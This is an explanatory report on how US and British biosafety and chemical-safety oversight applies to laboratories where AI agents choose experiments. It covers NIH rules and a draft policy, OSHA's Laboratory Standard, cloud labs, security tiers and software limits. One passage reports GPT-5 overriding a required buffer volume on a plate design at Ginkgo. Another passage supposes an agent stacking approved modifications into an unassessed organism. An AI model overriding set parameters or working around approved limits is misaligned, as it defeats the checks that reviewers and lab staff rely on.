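# Biosafety and chemical safety oversight of experiments run by AI agents

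## Laboratory safety review today, and what an AI lab agent does

Laboratory safety oversight is the system of reviews, written plans and appointed officers that universities and companies use to control work with dangerous organisms, toxins and chemicals. The United States has two such systems, which developed separately. A local committee reviews biological work under the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. A regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, governs chemical work. Both sets of rules were written when the scientist who planned an experiment either did it or stood near the person who did.

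In some laboratories, researchers have connected large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to robots and let the models choose what the robots do. Such a system, or lab agent, chooses experiments and sends instructions to laboratory equipment, with some freedom to decide the next step itself. How well existing safety rules fit a lab agent depends on what the rules require of people and how much the agent decides.

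### Biology: a committee approves the project

The biological rules go back to the 1970s, when scientists first learned to join DNA from different organisms. The first NIH Guidelines for such work date from 1976, according to *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*, by the training provider CITI Program. NIH has amended them many times since. In April 2024, NIH (2024) added requirements for organisms that carry a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. The Guidelines are a condition of funding rather than a statute, so an institution that breaks them can lose its NIH money.

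The institutional biosafety committee, a local body that reviews and approves work with biological hazards, is central to laboratory safety review. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains the full text of a proposed replacement for the Guidelines, keeps the main roles of the present system. Under the proposal, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project and answers to the institution for its safety, makes a first assessment of the risk, chooses suitable facilities and precautions, and submits a protocol. The committee then makes its own risk assessment and reviews the rooms, the procedures, and the training and expertise of the people who will do the work. If satisfied, it approves the project for up to three years and attaches conditions. The committee must have at least five members, including two who have no other tie to the institution and represent the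 surrounding community. Members may not take part in approving their own projects.

Once work begins, the biological safety officer does much of the checking. This specialist inspects laboratories, investigates incidents and advises the researchers and the committee. The draft requires an institution to have this officer only if it does high-containment work or handles gene-drive organisms. At other institutions, another official must take on the duties.

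Committees use two scales that newcomers easily confuse. Risk groups, numbered 1 to 4, classify organisms by how ill they make a healthy adult, how they spread, how small a dose infects, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. Ebola virus is in group 4. Containment levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, describe the laboratory's ventilation, safety cabinets, protective clothing, and working rules. The two numbers often match. A group 3 organism usually calls for a BSL-3 laboratory, but a committee may judge a weakened strain safe at a lower level, or want a higher level for a procedure that throws droplets into the air. Changing the procedure can therefore matter as much as changing the organism, which is important when software chooses the procedures.

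NIH is overhauling its biosafety rules. It announced the effort in September 2025 (NIH, 2025), held six regional listening sessions, and released a draft policy on 19 August 2026. Comments closed on 19 October. The current Guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, so they leave out unmodified natural pathogens. The draft would add natural organisms that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that propagate themselves), and would drop genetically modified plants. It would also lighten review by letting one member or a small group approve certain lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid (NIH, *Draft Policy Table of Changes*, 2026).

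NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) gave fall 2026 as the date for the final policy, but NIH does not appear to have published one by early December. While the comment period was still open, NIH's status page, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, listed the project in the phase before publication. The final policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will probably govern American laboratories well into 2027. The draft mentions artificial intelligence once, in its definition of a novel organism, as something a designer might use alongside synthetic biology. It does not address software that chooses or runs experiments.

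### Chemistry: the employer writes a plan

OSHA issued its Laboratory Standard (29 CFR 1910.1450) in 1990 to protect employees from exposure to hazardous chemicals. With some exceptions, it applies to all employers whose staff use such chemicals on a laboratory scale. It does not require an outside committee to approve experiments.

OSHA requires employers to have a chemical hygiene plan, a set of written procedures for protecting laboratory staff from hazardous chemicals. The plan must contain standard operating procedures, criteria for choosing protective measures, steps to make sure fume hoods work, and arrangements for training and medical care. It must also provide extra protection for particularly dangerous substances such as carcinogens. The employer must review the plan at least once a year. The employer must also name a chemical hygiene officer, an employee qualified by training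 or experience to give technical guidance on the plan, and may set up a chemical hygiene committee.

The plan must state which operations need prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee, a requirement that is especially important for agents. The Standard lets the employer choose those operations, so a chemist may need approval to try a new reaction at one company but not at another. Oversight in biology thus starts from a project approved by a committee, while in chemistry it starts from the employer's list. An agent that changes an experiment partway through a run therefore creates different problems for each system.

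### Routines, optimisers and agents

The term "autonomous laboratory" covers systems that differ greatly in what they decide. Many robotic laboratories repeat a fixed sequence of steps written by a person, regardless of the results. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes these from self-driving laboratories, in which software uses the last results to choose the next experiment and machines carry it out.

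Self-driving laboratories existed before language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces them to Eve, a robot that screened possible drugs and used each set of results to choose the next compounds. Its predecessor, Adam, had tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Most later systems relied on an optimiser, a program that adjusts a few set parameters to find the best result. Agents built on language models are less constrained, since they can read papers, write code, and change their method partway through.

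*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares an optimiser and an agent on the same robot and the same harmless task. The robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to a total of 250 microlitres, then measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each campaign had 48 tries at matching a target, over about four hours, and nobody intervened.

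The optimiser used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method. It began with 12 random mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicts the result of any untried mixture and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then applied the same rule 36 times, picking the mixture with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far and updating the model each time.

The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. It received the results so far and a place to run its own code, and had to work out its own method. In all three campaigns it tried equal parts of all the liquids, then each liquid alone. It then fitted several kinds of curve, checked the measurements for drift, and repeated similar mixtures once it judged the remaining error to be noise. It reached the three targets in 10, 23 and 11 tries. The optimiser needed 21 and 34 tries for the first two and never matched the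 third.

Three campaigns per method are thin evidence that agents search better, but the set-up matters more to a safety reviewer than the score. Both methods could only request volumes of the same four liquids, adding up to the same total, so the agent's ability to reason did not let it run any experiment that the other method couldn't. The prompt also hid the task by calling the inputs x and the outputs y, so the agent did not know it was mixing dyes. That is a fair experimental control with food colouring, but it also shows that an agent can run a real laboratory competently while knowing nothing about what is in the bottles.

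Agents can also do the job of the specialist who sets up an optimiser. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, built an agent that writes the program for a campaign, lets it run the repetitive loop, and takes back control when something needs interpreting. In one campaign, the agent adjusted a liquid formulation to change the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. It found and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and got the angle down to 67.8 degrees against a target of 65 ± 1. It then concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended a different formulation, whereas an ordinary optimiser would have kept searching within its existing parameters.

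On a second platform, the same agent ran a flow-chemistry reaction for five days and raised the yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. Ordinary software with fixed rules checked the agent's requests and rejected any that did not fit the equipment's reported state and capabilities. No chemistry could start until an on-site technician had certified where each vial was.

*Autonomy* is an imprecise term here. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) assigns a fixed optimiser the same level of autonomy as the replay of a fixed protocol, so long as a person or a set procedure prescribes the repetition. A safety reviewer has reason to separate the two. A committee can review a fixed protocol in full. For an optimiser, the reviewer can at least check the permitted range of each parameter and ask about the worst combination. For an agent, the reviewer needs to examine everything the equipment and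 its control software would accept, because the agent might request any of it.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

A far larger campaign shows how the decisions are divided in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, which runs automated experiments for remote customers. The task was to make cell-free protein synthesis, a technique that produces protein without living cells, cheaper. Staff break open *E. coli* bacteria, keep the machinery from inside them (the lysate), and add DNA that codes for the wanted protein, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the recipe is hard to tune by hand.

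Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, with 78 different mixtures to a plate and four copies of each. Software checked the design. Ginkgo's machines then dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates, and measured the glow of a fluorescent test protein. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them, and designed the next plates. The six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the whole project.

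GPT-5 chose the ingredients for each well and their amounts. It had no data for the first round, so it relied on its training. It interpreted the results, proposed explanations, and requested more than 20 ingredients that were not on the list. From the fourth round on, it could also search the web and run its own analyses.

People decided nearly everything else, including the goal and the test protein. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that drive the machines, and GPT-5 could not change them. Its designs had to pass a validation program that fixed the plate layout, the controls, the available ingredients and the permitted volumes. So many failed that the team generated twice as many designs as it needed. When GPT-5 asked for new ingredients, staff bought those that were for sale and left out the rest, including most of the enzymes. When GPT-5 noted in its first notebook entries that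 identical wells gave widely different results, staff reformulated the stock solutions and tested them by hand. The paper credits eight people with preparing, loading and unloading materials, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Ginkgo Bioworks advertised the work as done "with minimal human involvement", which is a fair description of how the mixtures were chosen but understates people's role in the rest.

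The campaign's best mixture made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and raised the yield by 27%. Ginkgo now sells an improved mix. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because the large jump came in the fourth round, just after staff had improved the DNA and the lysate, and GPT-5 received the paper reporting the previous record in that same round. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six came out in amounts large enough to see on a standard gel.

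Two of the 480 plates had basic design errors, a rate that Smith and colleagues reasonably present as low. On one plate, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a base buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held more than the intended 20 microlitres. The team then added a check to prevent this. On another, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only glucose and ribose. Both designs had passed validation. The checks listed in the paper cover whether the machines can run an experiment and whether it has its controls, but not whether it is dangerous. That gap hardly mattered with sugars and salts in a 20-microlitre drop, but overriding a volume could cause an accident with a reagent that heats up when too much is added.

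In the first three rounds, the team also had a second language model act as a principal investigator, criticising and scoring GPT-5's designs. Good mixtures came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling after the team dropped the scoring. The scores were for scientific merit, so this was not a test of an AI safety reviewer, but the results do not support using a prompted model to fill the investigator's role.

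### Four assumptions

Both review systems take four things for granted, and lab agents put pressure on each.

The rules assume that a person proposes the work. Under NIH's rules, the principal investigator assesses the risk and submits the protocol, and the committee reviews it. At Ginkgo, people proposed the project and supplied its ingredients, but no person proposed any of the 29,527 individual mixtures.

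The rules also assume that a trained person does the work. A biosafety committee must assess the training and expertise of personnel, and OSHA requires employers to train staff before they are exposed to a new hazard. At Ginkgo, the eight people who loaded the machines were trained, but a model chose what went into the wells and the machines filled them.

The Laboratory Standard is written around workers who are in the room with the hazard. It defines an employee as someone who may be exposed to hazardous chemicals in the course of the job, and laboratory scale as work with containers that one person can handle easily and safely. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials past midnight with nobody present. If a spill happens while the lab is empty, nobody is exposed at that moment, but the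 technician who arrives in the morning still has to deal with it and may not know that it happened.

Finally, the rules assume that a person notices trouble and reports it. OSHA wants staff to learn warning signs such as the look and smell of an escaping chemical. NIH relies on the investigator and the safety officer to report incidents, including serious ones within a day. When a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab, the robots stop and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, then logs in from bed to check the cameras. This arrangement can catch faults that stop the machines, but it may miss those that don't. Ginkgo's two flawed plates ran to the end, and people found the mistakes afterwards.

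## Which agent-run experiments the rules cover

Whether a safety rule covers an experiment depends on who pays for the research, what material it uses, or who could be exposed. NIH's rules combine the first two criteria, while OSHA's Laboratory Standard relies mainly on the third. None of these criteria depends on whether a person or an AI agent chose the experiment, so using an agent doesn't by itself trigger a review or remove the need for one. An agent can still affect coverage by changing the material, scale or location of the work.

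### NIH money brings in the whole institution

The current Guidelines apply to any institution that receives NIH funding for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA, as the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains. The institution must follow them in all its research of that kind, whoever funds it. The reason, according to an overview by Nova Southeastern University, is that biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution practices it.

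The draft NIH policy would apply more widely. If an institution received any amount of NIH funding, the policy would cover all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards that the institution conducts or sponsors. A university whose only NIH grant pays for a survey of smokers would therefore need a biosafety committee for its privately funded virus research.

Institutions without NIH money are only "encouraged" to follow the policy, and NIH asked commenters how it might persuade these institutions to do so. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, told NIH (2026) that the policy should apply universally and become law, which a grant condition cannot achieve.

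A privately funded start-up can use a lab agent to engineer bacteria without any NIH requirement that a committee review the work. The main federal oversight that applies regardless of funding is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers certain high-risk pathogens and toxins to register. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) lists the federal mechanisms for overseeing biological research, and this program is the only one on the list that does not depend on federal funding.

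The White House's new policy on dangerous pathogen research likewise concerns federally funded work, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The administration also plans to control privately funded research, but that would need legislation from Congress, according to the Chinese-language account in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). For now, the start-up's federal biosafety duties depend largely on whether it handles a listed pathogen or toxin.

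### The same machine, a different piece of DNA

Under the draft, research involves a biohazard if it carries a known or potential risk to human health and uses at least one of the following:

- natural bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause disease in humans
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants
- toxins, prions and other proteins that clump together and spread
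- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of the above.

The draft defines a toxin as a protein or peptide, so the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin, a small molecule, would count only as a chemical. Some microbiologists told NIH (2026) that certain experiments with toxins belong under chemical safety anyway. Some of them also thought non-biomedical plant research was outside a biosafety committee's job, while others feared a gap in oversight wherever the Department of Agriculture does not require a permit. Under the draft, an agent could generally engineer crop plants without committee review.

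The draft mentions artificial intelligence only once, in its definition of a novel organism, which is one that does not exist in nature and that someone has deliberately designed. If the standard federal biosafety manual gives no risk group or minimum containment level for such an organism, both NIH and the committee must approve the work before it starts. The organism's novelty triggers this extra review, so it applies whether a person or an AI designed the organism.

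Cell-free work, such as GPT-5's protein campaign at Ginkgo, probably falls outside committee review. The current Guidelines exempt recombinant DNA that is not in an organism or virus, as UC Santa Barbara's *FAQs about experiments that are exempt from the NIH Guidelines* explains. The draft defines genetic modification as a change to cells, organisms or viruses, and a lysate is only the contents of broken cells. But the draft would cover growing the bacteria that supply the lysate if the strain were genetically modified.

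The draft's list of work that a single committee member may approve makes this less certain. It includes research with plasmids (small rings of DNA) that carry "reporter" genes, which produce something easy to measure, such as the fluorescent protein in GPT-5's campaign. The list does not specify whether the plasmid has to be inside a cell. The scope section suggests that it does, but a cautious committee could read the list as also covering plasmids outside cells.

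Exempting a fluorescent protein in a 20-microlitre drop is reasonable. But if the DNA in the same drop coded for a toxin, the work would fall into the draft's third category and need approval. An agent free to choose its own DNA could therefore move a project from exempt to reviewable between rounds with no visible change on the bench, because the robots, the lysate and most of the reagents could stay the same. This problem did not arise at Ginkgo because people had fixed the protein in advance. An institution that relies on the cell-free exemption would be wise to fix the DNA in advance too, or to have someone check every change to it.

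### What one person can handle

OSHA's Laboratory Standard applies to employers regardless of how they are funded, so the privately funded start-up must comply if its staff use hazardous chemicals in a laboratory. But federal OSHA has no authority over state and local government employers, including state universities. The Standard does not bind those employers unless their state runs its own OSHA-approved programme, in which case the state agency covers them.

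The Standard covers only "laboratory use", meaning work that meets four conditions. The work must be on a laboratory scale, involve multiple procedures or chemicals, and neither belong to a production process nor simulate one. Protective practices and equipment must also be available and in common use.

OSHA defines laboratory scale as work in which the containers are "designed to be easily and safely manipulated by one person". The definition does not require a person to handle the containers, so a robot filling a 384-well plate is working on a laboratory scale because one person could easily pick up the plate. The definition also does not limit how many containers are used or how fast they are moved. A robot could therefore process thousands of vials in a week and use more solvent than any chemist at a bench while remaining within the definition.

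A large reactor bolted to the floor would fail the test, even if a machine could run it safely. The employer would then have to follow OSHA's separate standards for individual substances, but the Standard would no longer require a chemical hygiene plan, including its list of operations that need prior approval.

The condition on production could matter more, because companies often use self-driving laboratories to tune processes they plan to use in manufacturing. OSHA excludes procedures that "in any way simulate a production process". The agent in *La Agente Óptima* ran a flow reactor for five days to raise its yield, which is close to simulating production. Most chemists would call this research, and an inspector might well agree, but the wording is open to dispute.

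The Standard is also limited to chemicals that threaten health, including gases that suffocate by displacing air. It classes explosive and flammable properties as physical hazards, which don't bring a chemical within its scope. A fire may be the worst thing that can happen in an unattended laboratory. Many flammable solvents are still covered because they also harm health, and other OSHA rules deal with fire.

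In an automated laboratory, people still load the machines, clear jams, replace pumps and take out the waste. The Standard defines an employee as anyone who "may be exposed" in the course of the job, so a technician who comes in once a day is enough to bring the laboratory under it. OSHA exempts laboratory uses with "no potential for employee exposure", and an operator might argue that a sealed robotic cell qualifies, but the regulation's examples are reagent strips and pregnancy test kits, which are very different from a robot handling open bottles of acid.

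The Standard would therefore not apply if a company managed without such a technician, even if a leak could reach the street. The NIH rules, by contrast, cover research in containment facilities whether or not anyone is in the room, and their test is risk to human health in general.

OSHA requires employers to assume that a by-product of unknown composition is hazardous if it is produced in a laboratory. This rule is especially relevant to agents because an agent that tries combinations nobody has tried before will sometimes make such by-products.

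### City permits and British law

Some cities regulate laboratories regardless of how they are funded. In Boston, any public or private entity needs a one-year permit to run a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, or to use recombinant DNA at BSL-2 or above. The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019) also require each permit holder to have a biosafety committee with at least two community representatives, one of whom the Commission must approve. The Commission receives the committee's minutes every year, can inspect without notice, and must approve each BSL-3 project. The start-up would therefore face much the same review as a university, but it would not need a permit if its agent worked only with harmless engineered bacteria at BSL-1.

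Cambridge has a broader rule. The city began regulating recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and The Harvard Crimson reported in 1981 that the council had extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial research and manufacturing. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) requires an annual permit for every person who proposes to use recombinant DNA, and "person" includes corporations. The permit holder must follow the NIH Guidelines, write a safety manual, train its staff and accept inspections. The fine is only $300 per violation per day, but the health commissioner can close a laboratory at once if it poses an immediate and severe threat.

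The Cambridge Public Health Department (2023) says these rules benefit companies, in part by making oversight predictable and giving them public credibility. It also notes that MassBio, the state's biotechnology trade group, grades towns partly on whether they have such rules.

NIH plans to replace its Guidelines, and the rules that then apply in Cambridge will depend on whether the city's lawyers treat the change as an abolition or a "substitution". If it is an abolition, the city's ordinance keeps the last version of the Guidelines in force, and Cambridge companies would go on following rules that NIH had dropped. If it is a substitution, the new policy takes effect in the city unless the commissioner acts on it within sixty days. The draft policy looks more like a substitution, so its wider definition of a biohazard would probably apply to private companies in Cambridge as well.

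Unlike city rules, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply throughout Great Britain. They cover anyone who uses genetically modified organisms in a contained facility, so a company with no public money has the same duties as a university. The user must assess the risk, take advice from a genetic modification safety committee, and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, before first using the premises. Riskier activities need their own notifications, and those in the two highest risk classes also need the regulator's consent. Cell-free reactions would probably fall outside these regulations too, because the regulations count something as an organism only if it can replicate or transfer genetic material.

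Britain's Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH) cover both chemicals and biological agents. They apply to workplaces generally and have no equivalent of OSHA's laboratory scale. An employer's main duties extend beyond its employees, as far as is reasonably practicable, to anyone else the work may affect, so an employer that replaced its staff with robots would still have a duty to the people next door.

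### When the agent orders from another state

Suppose a scientist at an NIH-funded university uses an agent to send experiments to a cloud laboratory in another state. The draft covers research "conducted at or sponsored by" the university, so it should still cover experiments bought with university money. But the draft does not define "sponsored", so it is less clear whether it covers experiments run on free credits from the cloud laboratory or ordered by the agent through a personal account.

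The cloud laboratory's obligations are also uncertain. No covered research may begin until "the institution conducting the research" has given NIH a written assurance that it will comply, and NIH has approved it. Read literally, that phrase would include a company that runs a university's experiments but has never taken NIH money. NIH would then be regulating commercial laboratories through their customers, a large step that the draft does not discuss. The university's committee would also have to assess the company's rooms and staff, which may be far away.

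OSHA places the duties on the employer of the people who could be exposed, which here is the cloud laboratory. The university's chemical hygiene officer has no formal role, even though the university's agent chose the chemicals. If the cloud laboratory makes a hazardous substance and ships it to the scientist, it must supply a label and a safety data sheet. City permit requirements depend on the laboratory's address.

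Much therefore depends on the cloud laboratory's own checks. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024), D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab said his company vets both users and experiments to make sure that an experiment is physically possible, safe and free of biosecurity concerns. He was describing laboratories that ran experiments designed by people. Checking a customer's identity shows whose account it is, but not whether anyone read the order before the agent sent it. A cloud laboratory could ask customers to declare which orders come from agents and to name a person who is responsible for them.

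Checks on materials seem weaker. For *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (2026), Smith, Hanke and colleagues interviewed 21 people in late 2025, including five operators and scientists from automated laboratories. The operators said they did not currently sequence the biological samples that customers sent in, although some organisations may do so voluntarily. None of the federal regulations covered in the paper requires sequencing. Rules that depend on the material work only if someone knows what it is, and a cloud laboratory may have only the customer's description.

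### Tiers based on what a laboratory could make

Smith, Hanke and colleagues propose classifying automated laboratories by their latent capability, meaning what they could produce if an attacker took full control. Existing rules are based on what a laboratory knowingly handles, so a facility that works only with harmless organisms may face light oversight even if its equipment could make something much more dangerous. The proposal has three tiers and splits the highest in two. Each level keeps the safeguards of the one below.

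| Tier | What the laboratory could make | Checks on customers | Checks on orders and samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-0 | No organisms, viruses or nucleic acids | Standard practice | Standard practice |
| AST-1 | Organisms, viruses or nucleic acids, with no established ability to make pathogens | Basic identity check, such as an institutional e-mail address | Screening of ordered DNA sequences |
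| AST-2 Low | Pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4 or on the select-agent list, or re-engineered proteins relevant to pathogens | Watchlist and government checks | Screening of protocols; sequencing of everything that comes in |
| AST-2 High | The same as AST-2 Low, in a laboratory where misuse would be easier or do more damage | Alerts shared between laboratories; checks on who owns and pays for the account | Sequencing of everything that goes out |

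A laboratory can move from Low to High if it accepts customers' samples, ships biological material out, can produce large amounts, or can make a pathogen with little effort. The thresholds are left for industry and regulators to settle. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff, stronger computer security and outside audits.

Classifying a laboratory by its capabilities suits lab agents better than classifying it by its current contents, because an agent may request anything the equipment will accept. The paper's definition of an automated laboratory also applies whether a person or an AI system designs the experiments.

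However, the scheme has large gaps as a safety measure. It is meant to stop deliberate misuse, so its criteria concern pathogens and the proteins related to them. A chemistry laboratory that can make explosives but no organisms or nucleic acids would be in AST-0. Non-infectious toxins do not count towards AST-2 either, although the paper warns that a unit conversion error could lead an automated laboratory to make a dangerous quantity of toxin. GPT-5 made a unit conversion error at Ginkgo, with harmless ingredients. A laboratory prone to the same mistake with a toxin could be in AST-1, where the added safeguards are mostly identity checks, DNA screening and basic computer security.

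The tiers are only a proposal, and the authors expect adoption to begin with voluntary self-assessment. Most of the operators and biosecurity experts they interviewed did not think today's automated laboratories could make pathogens without extensive work by people on site, but nobody has tested this. An unassessed laboratory equipped for biology goes into AST-1 by default, so a more capable one would get AST-1's lighter checks until someone assessed it.

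## What a biosafety committee approves when an agent chooses the experiments

A biosafety committee can approve a specific experiment, which the protocol describes with a named strain, a named gene and a sequence of steps. Or it can approve limits on the materials, quantities, conditions, equipment and number of runs, and let the laboratory choose any experiment within them. Committees already leave human scientists some latitude, since no protocol lists every incubation time. The choice between the two kinds of approval matters far more with a lab agent, because nobody can describe in advance an experiment that the agent will design from earlier results. A full description of GPT-5's campaign at Ginkgo would have listed 29,527 mixtures, and when the project began nobody knew what most of them would be.

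### What the draft policy requires

Under NIH's draft policy, the investigator and the committee must both finish risk assessments before research starts. The assessments cover the biohazard, any genetic modification, and what the laboratory will do with the material, such as using needles or growing large volumes.

An approval lasts at most three years, after which the investigator must register the project again and the committee must review it again. Until then, the laboratory must get approval before making any change with "potential impact on the original biosafety assessment".

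The member or small group that could approve lower-risk research, such as work with well-characterised cell lines, could also approve "minor amendments" to existing projects without waiting for the full committee. These reviewers could refer a case to the full committee. They would have to notify the committee of every approval and report it in full at the next meeting for the minutes, which the institution publishes. The draft does not define "minor", but it requires the reviewer to be a committee member, so a laboratory could not delegate the decision to a second AI model.

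NIH's draft policy does not mention approving a range of experiments, and one sentence seems to count against it: investigators and committees "must conduct a risk assessment for each specific experiment". That sentence comes from a passage on choosing a containment level and is meant to prevent people from copying the standard manual's recommendation without considering the work being done. Read literally, it would require 1,000 assessments a day for an agent that runs 1,000 different experiments a day. A committee could reasonably treat a bounded family of experiments as one experiment if it has assessed the most dangerous experiment in the family. The draft also lets committees attach conditions to an approval, which could include limits on the agent. NIH could clarify whether this kind of approval is allowed by adding a sentence to the final policy.

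### When a new plan counts as a change

Universities' current amendment rules are poorly suited to agents. Ohio State University's *biosafety protocols and amendments* calls for an amendment even when new recombinant DNA, such as a gene for a fluorescent protein, leaves the safety precautions unchanged. The University of Minnesota's *Amendments to IBC Applications* sends most changes in experimental procedure to the full committee, while changes in staff and funding get only an administrative check. Boston University likewise sends technical changes to the full committee and expedites new grant titles, rooms and laboratory members. Agents constantly change procedures, not administrative details, so almost all their changes would go through the slowest review.

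In March, ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for biosafety, proposed a more flexible system to NIH, with three tiers of review. New strains that do not affect a project's risk profile would go in the lowest tier, where registration or a check by the biological safety officer could be enough. For moderate-risk work, each institution would write its own criteria for quick review, based on its research and its reviewers' expertise. The proposal does not mention agents, but it would let a committee write criteria for them.

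The draft policy's test suits agents better than the universities' lists do because it depends on the risk assessment, not the plan. An agent can rewrite its plan every hour without making what the draft counts as a change, as long as each new plan stays within what the committee assessed.

Suppose a committee has approved growing a harmless strain of *E. coli* at 25 to 40 degrees, in volumes of up to 50 millilitres, and breaking the cells open with an enzyme. The assessment already covers moving from 30 to 37 degrees, so that is not a change. Moving to a ten-litre vessel is a change, because the committee never considered a spill of that size. Breaking the cells with ultrasound is also a change, because it can throw droplets into the air. The agent might list all three in its plan as routine adjustments to raise the yield.

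Repetition is harder to judge because the draft's definition of genetic modification includes stable changes that a laboratory introduces by passaging (repeatedly moving an organism to fresh medium so that it grows for many generations). An agent that regrows its best culture every day could therefore modify an organism without ordering any DNA, and nobody could predict when. A cap on the number of transfers is easier to enforce than an instruction to notice when the organism has changed.

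### The review load

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 new conditions a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the committee instead approves limits and only conditions outside them need review, then at one such condition in 1,000, review takes ten minutes a day.

The reviewer's daily workload is the number of conditions multiplied by the share that fall outside the limits and the time each review takes. The committee mainly controls the share. At 1% the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day, and at 5% more than eight hours. Very tight limits would therefore bring back the original problem, and very loose limits would leave nothing to review. Tracking the share during a project is also useful, because a sudden rise may mean that the agent has moved away from the work the committee had in mind.

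These figures are illustrative, but their scale is realistic. Spending ten minutes on each of Ginkgo's mixtures would have taken about 4,900 hours, more than two years of one person's work, for a campaign that lasted six months.

The ten-minute figure depends on letting one person decide, which NIH's current Guidelines forbid. Until a new policy takes effect, a request that needs approval has to wait for the committee. The figure also depends on software catching the one request in 1,000 that falls outside the limits, because nobody reviews a request that the software misses.

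Autonomous platforms run experiments too quickly for people to review each one. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, expect some oversight to move into the platforms themselves. They propose limits on the goals, reagents and steps that a platform may use, with human checkpoints before high-risk actions. They also want identifiable investigators and committees to remain accountable.

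### Permitted steps, unassessed organism

Limits can fail even when the agent obeys them all. Suppose a committee approves a project on baker's yeast in which an agent may insert any gene from a list of ten, all from harmless organisms. Some of the genes change the yeast's colour or smell, and others help it survive salt, cold or drying. The committee considers the effect of each gene in ordinary yeast and finds no cause for concern.

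The agent inserts a gene for salt tolerance into yeast and keeps the best strain. It then adds a gene for cold tolerance to that strain, and later one for drying tolerance. Each request is for an approved gene in an approved species, so the software accepts it. After a month the laboratory has a yeast that tolerates salt, cold and drying, and nobody has assessed it. This yeast would not hurt anyone, but the committee's assumption that escaped yeast would soon die may no longer hold.

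The committee assessed ten modified yeasts. Its limits allow any combination of the ten genes, which makes 1,023 possible yeasts (2¹⁰ − 1), so it assessed less than 1% of what it allowed.

The draft policy has a method for assessing combinations. It applies to organisms with sequences from several sources, where the parent organism may no longer be obvious. The assessment must include at least three levels:

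1. the risk group of each organism that supplied a sequence
2. the functions that the sequences may encode, such as the ability to cause disease or to spread
3. the probability that the sequences will act together to produce a new effect.

Assessors start by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. They must also consider the highest risk group among the sources and how much of the genome came from each.

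The yeast raises no concern at the first level, since every source is harmless. At the second, each function looks benign by itself. Only the third level covers the combined effect of salt, cold and drying tolerance. The yeast still has an obvious parent, so the draft might not strictly require the third-level analysis. A committee would be wise to do it anyway for any project in which an agent can add one modification on top of another.

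The limits would work better if the software checked each request against all the modifications already in the strain, and if the committee capped how many a strain can have. A cap of two added genes would allow 55 yeasts (ten with one gene and 45 with two), few enough for a committee to consider properly. Adding a third gene would then need a person's approval.

### How software enforces limits

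*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework from a group of Chinese universities, research institutes and a company, describes how to turn written limits into checks that a machine can enforce. It borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. In a laboratory, the domain is a set of inequalities. The software describes the state of the laboratory as a list of values, *x*, which includes temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material. Each limit is a function *cᵢ* that must not rise above zero:

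*cᵢ(x)* ≤ 0

If a vessel may hold at most 50 millilitres, the function is the volume minus 50, and it passes when the result is zero or below. A vessel with 60 millilitres gives +10 and fails. The laboratory is inside its domain only when every function passes.

The formula also helps explain why the yeast limits failed. The list *x* has to include everything the committee cares about. If it includes temperature and volume but not the number of genes added to a strain, no inequality can stop the agent from adding another.

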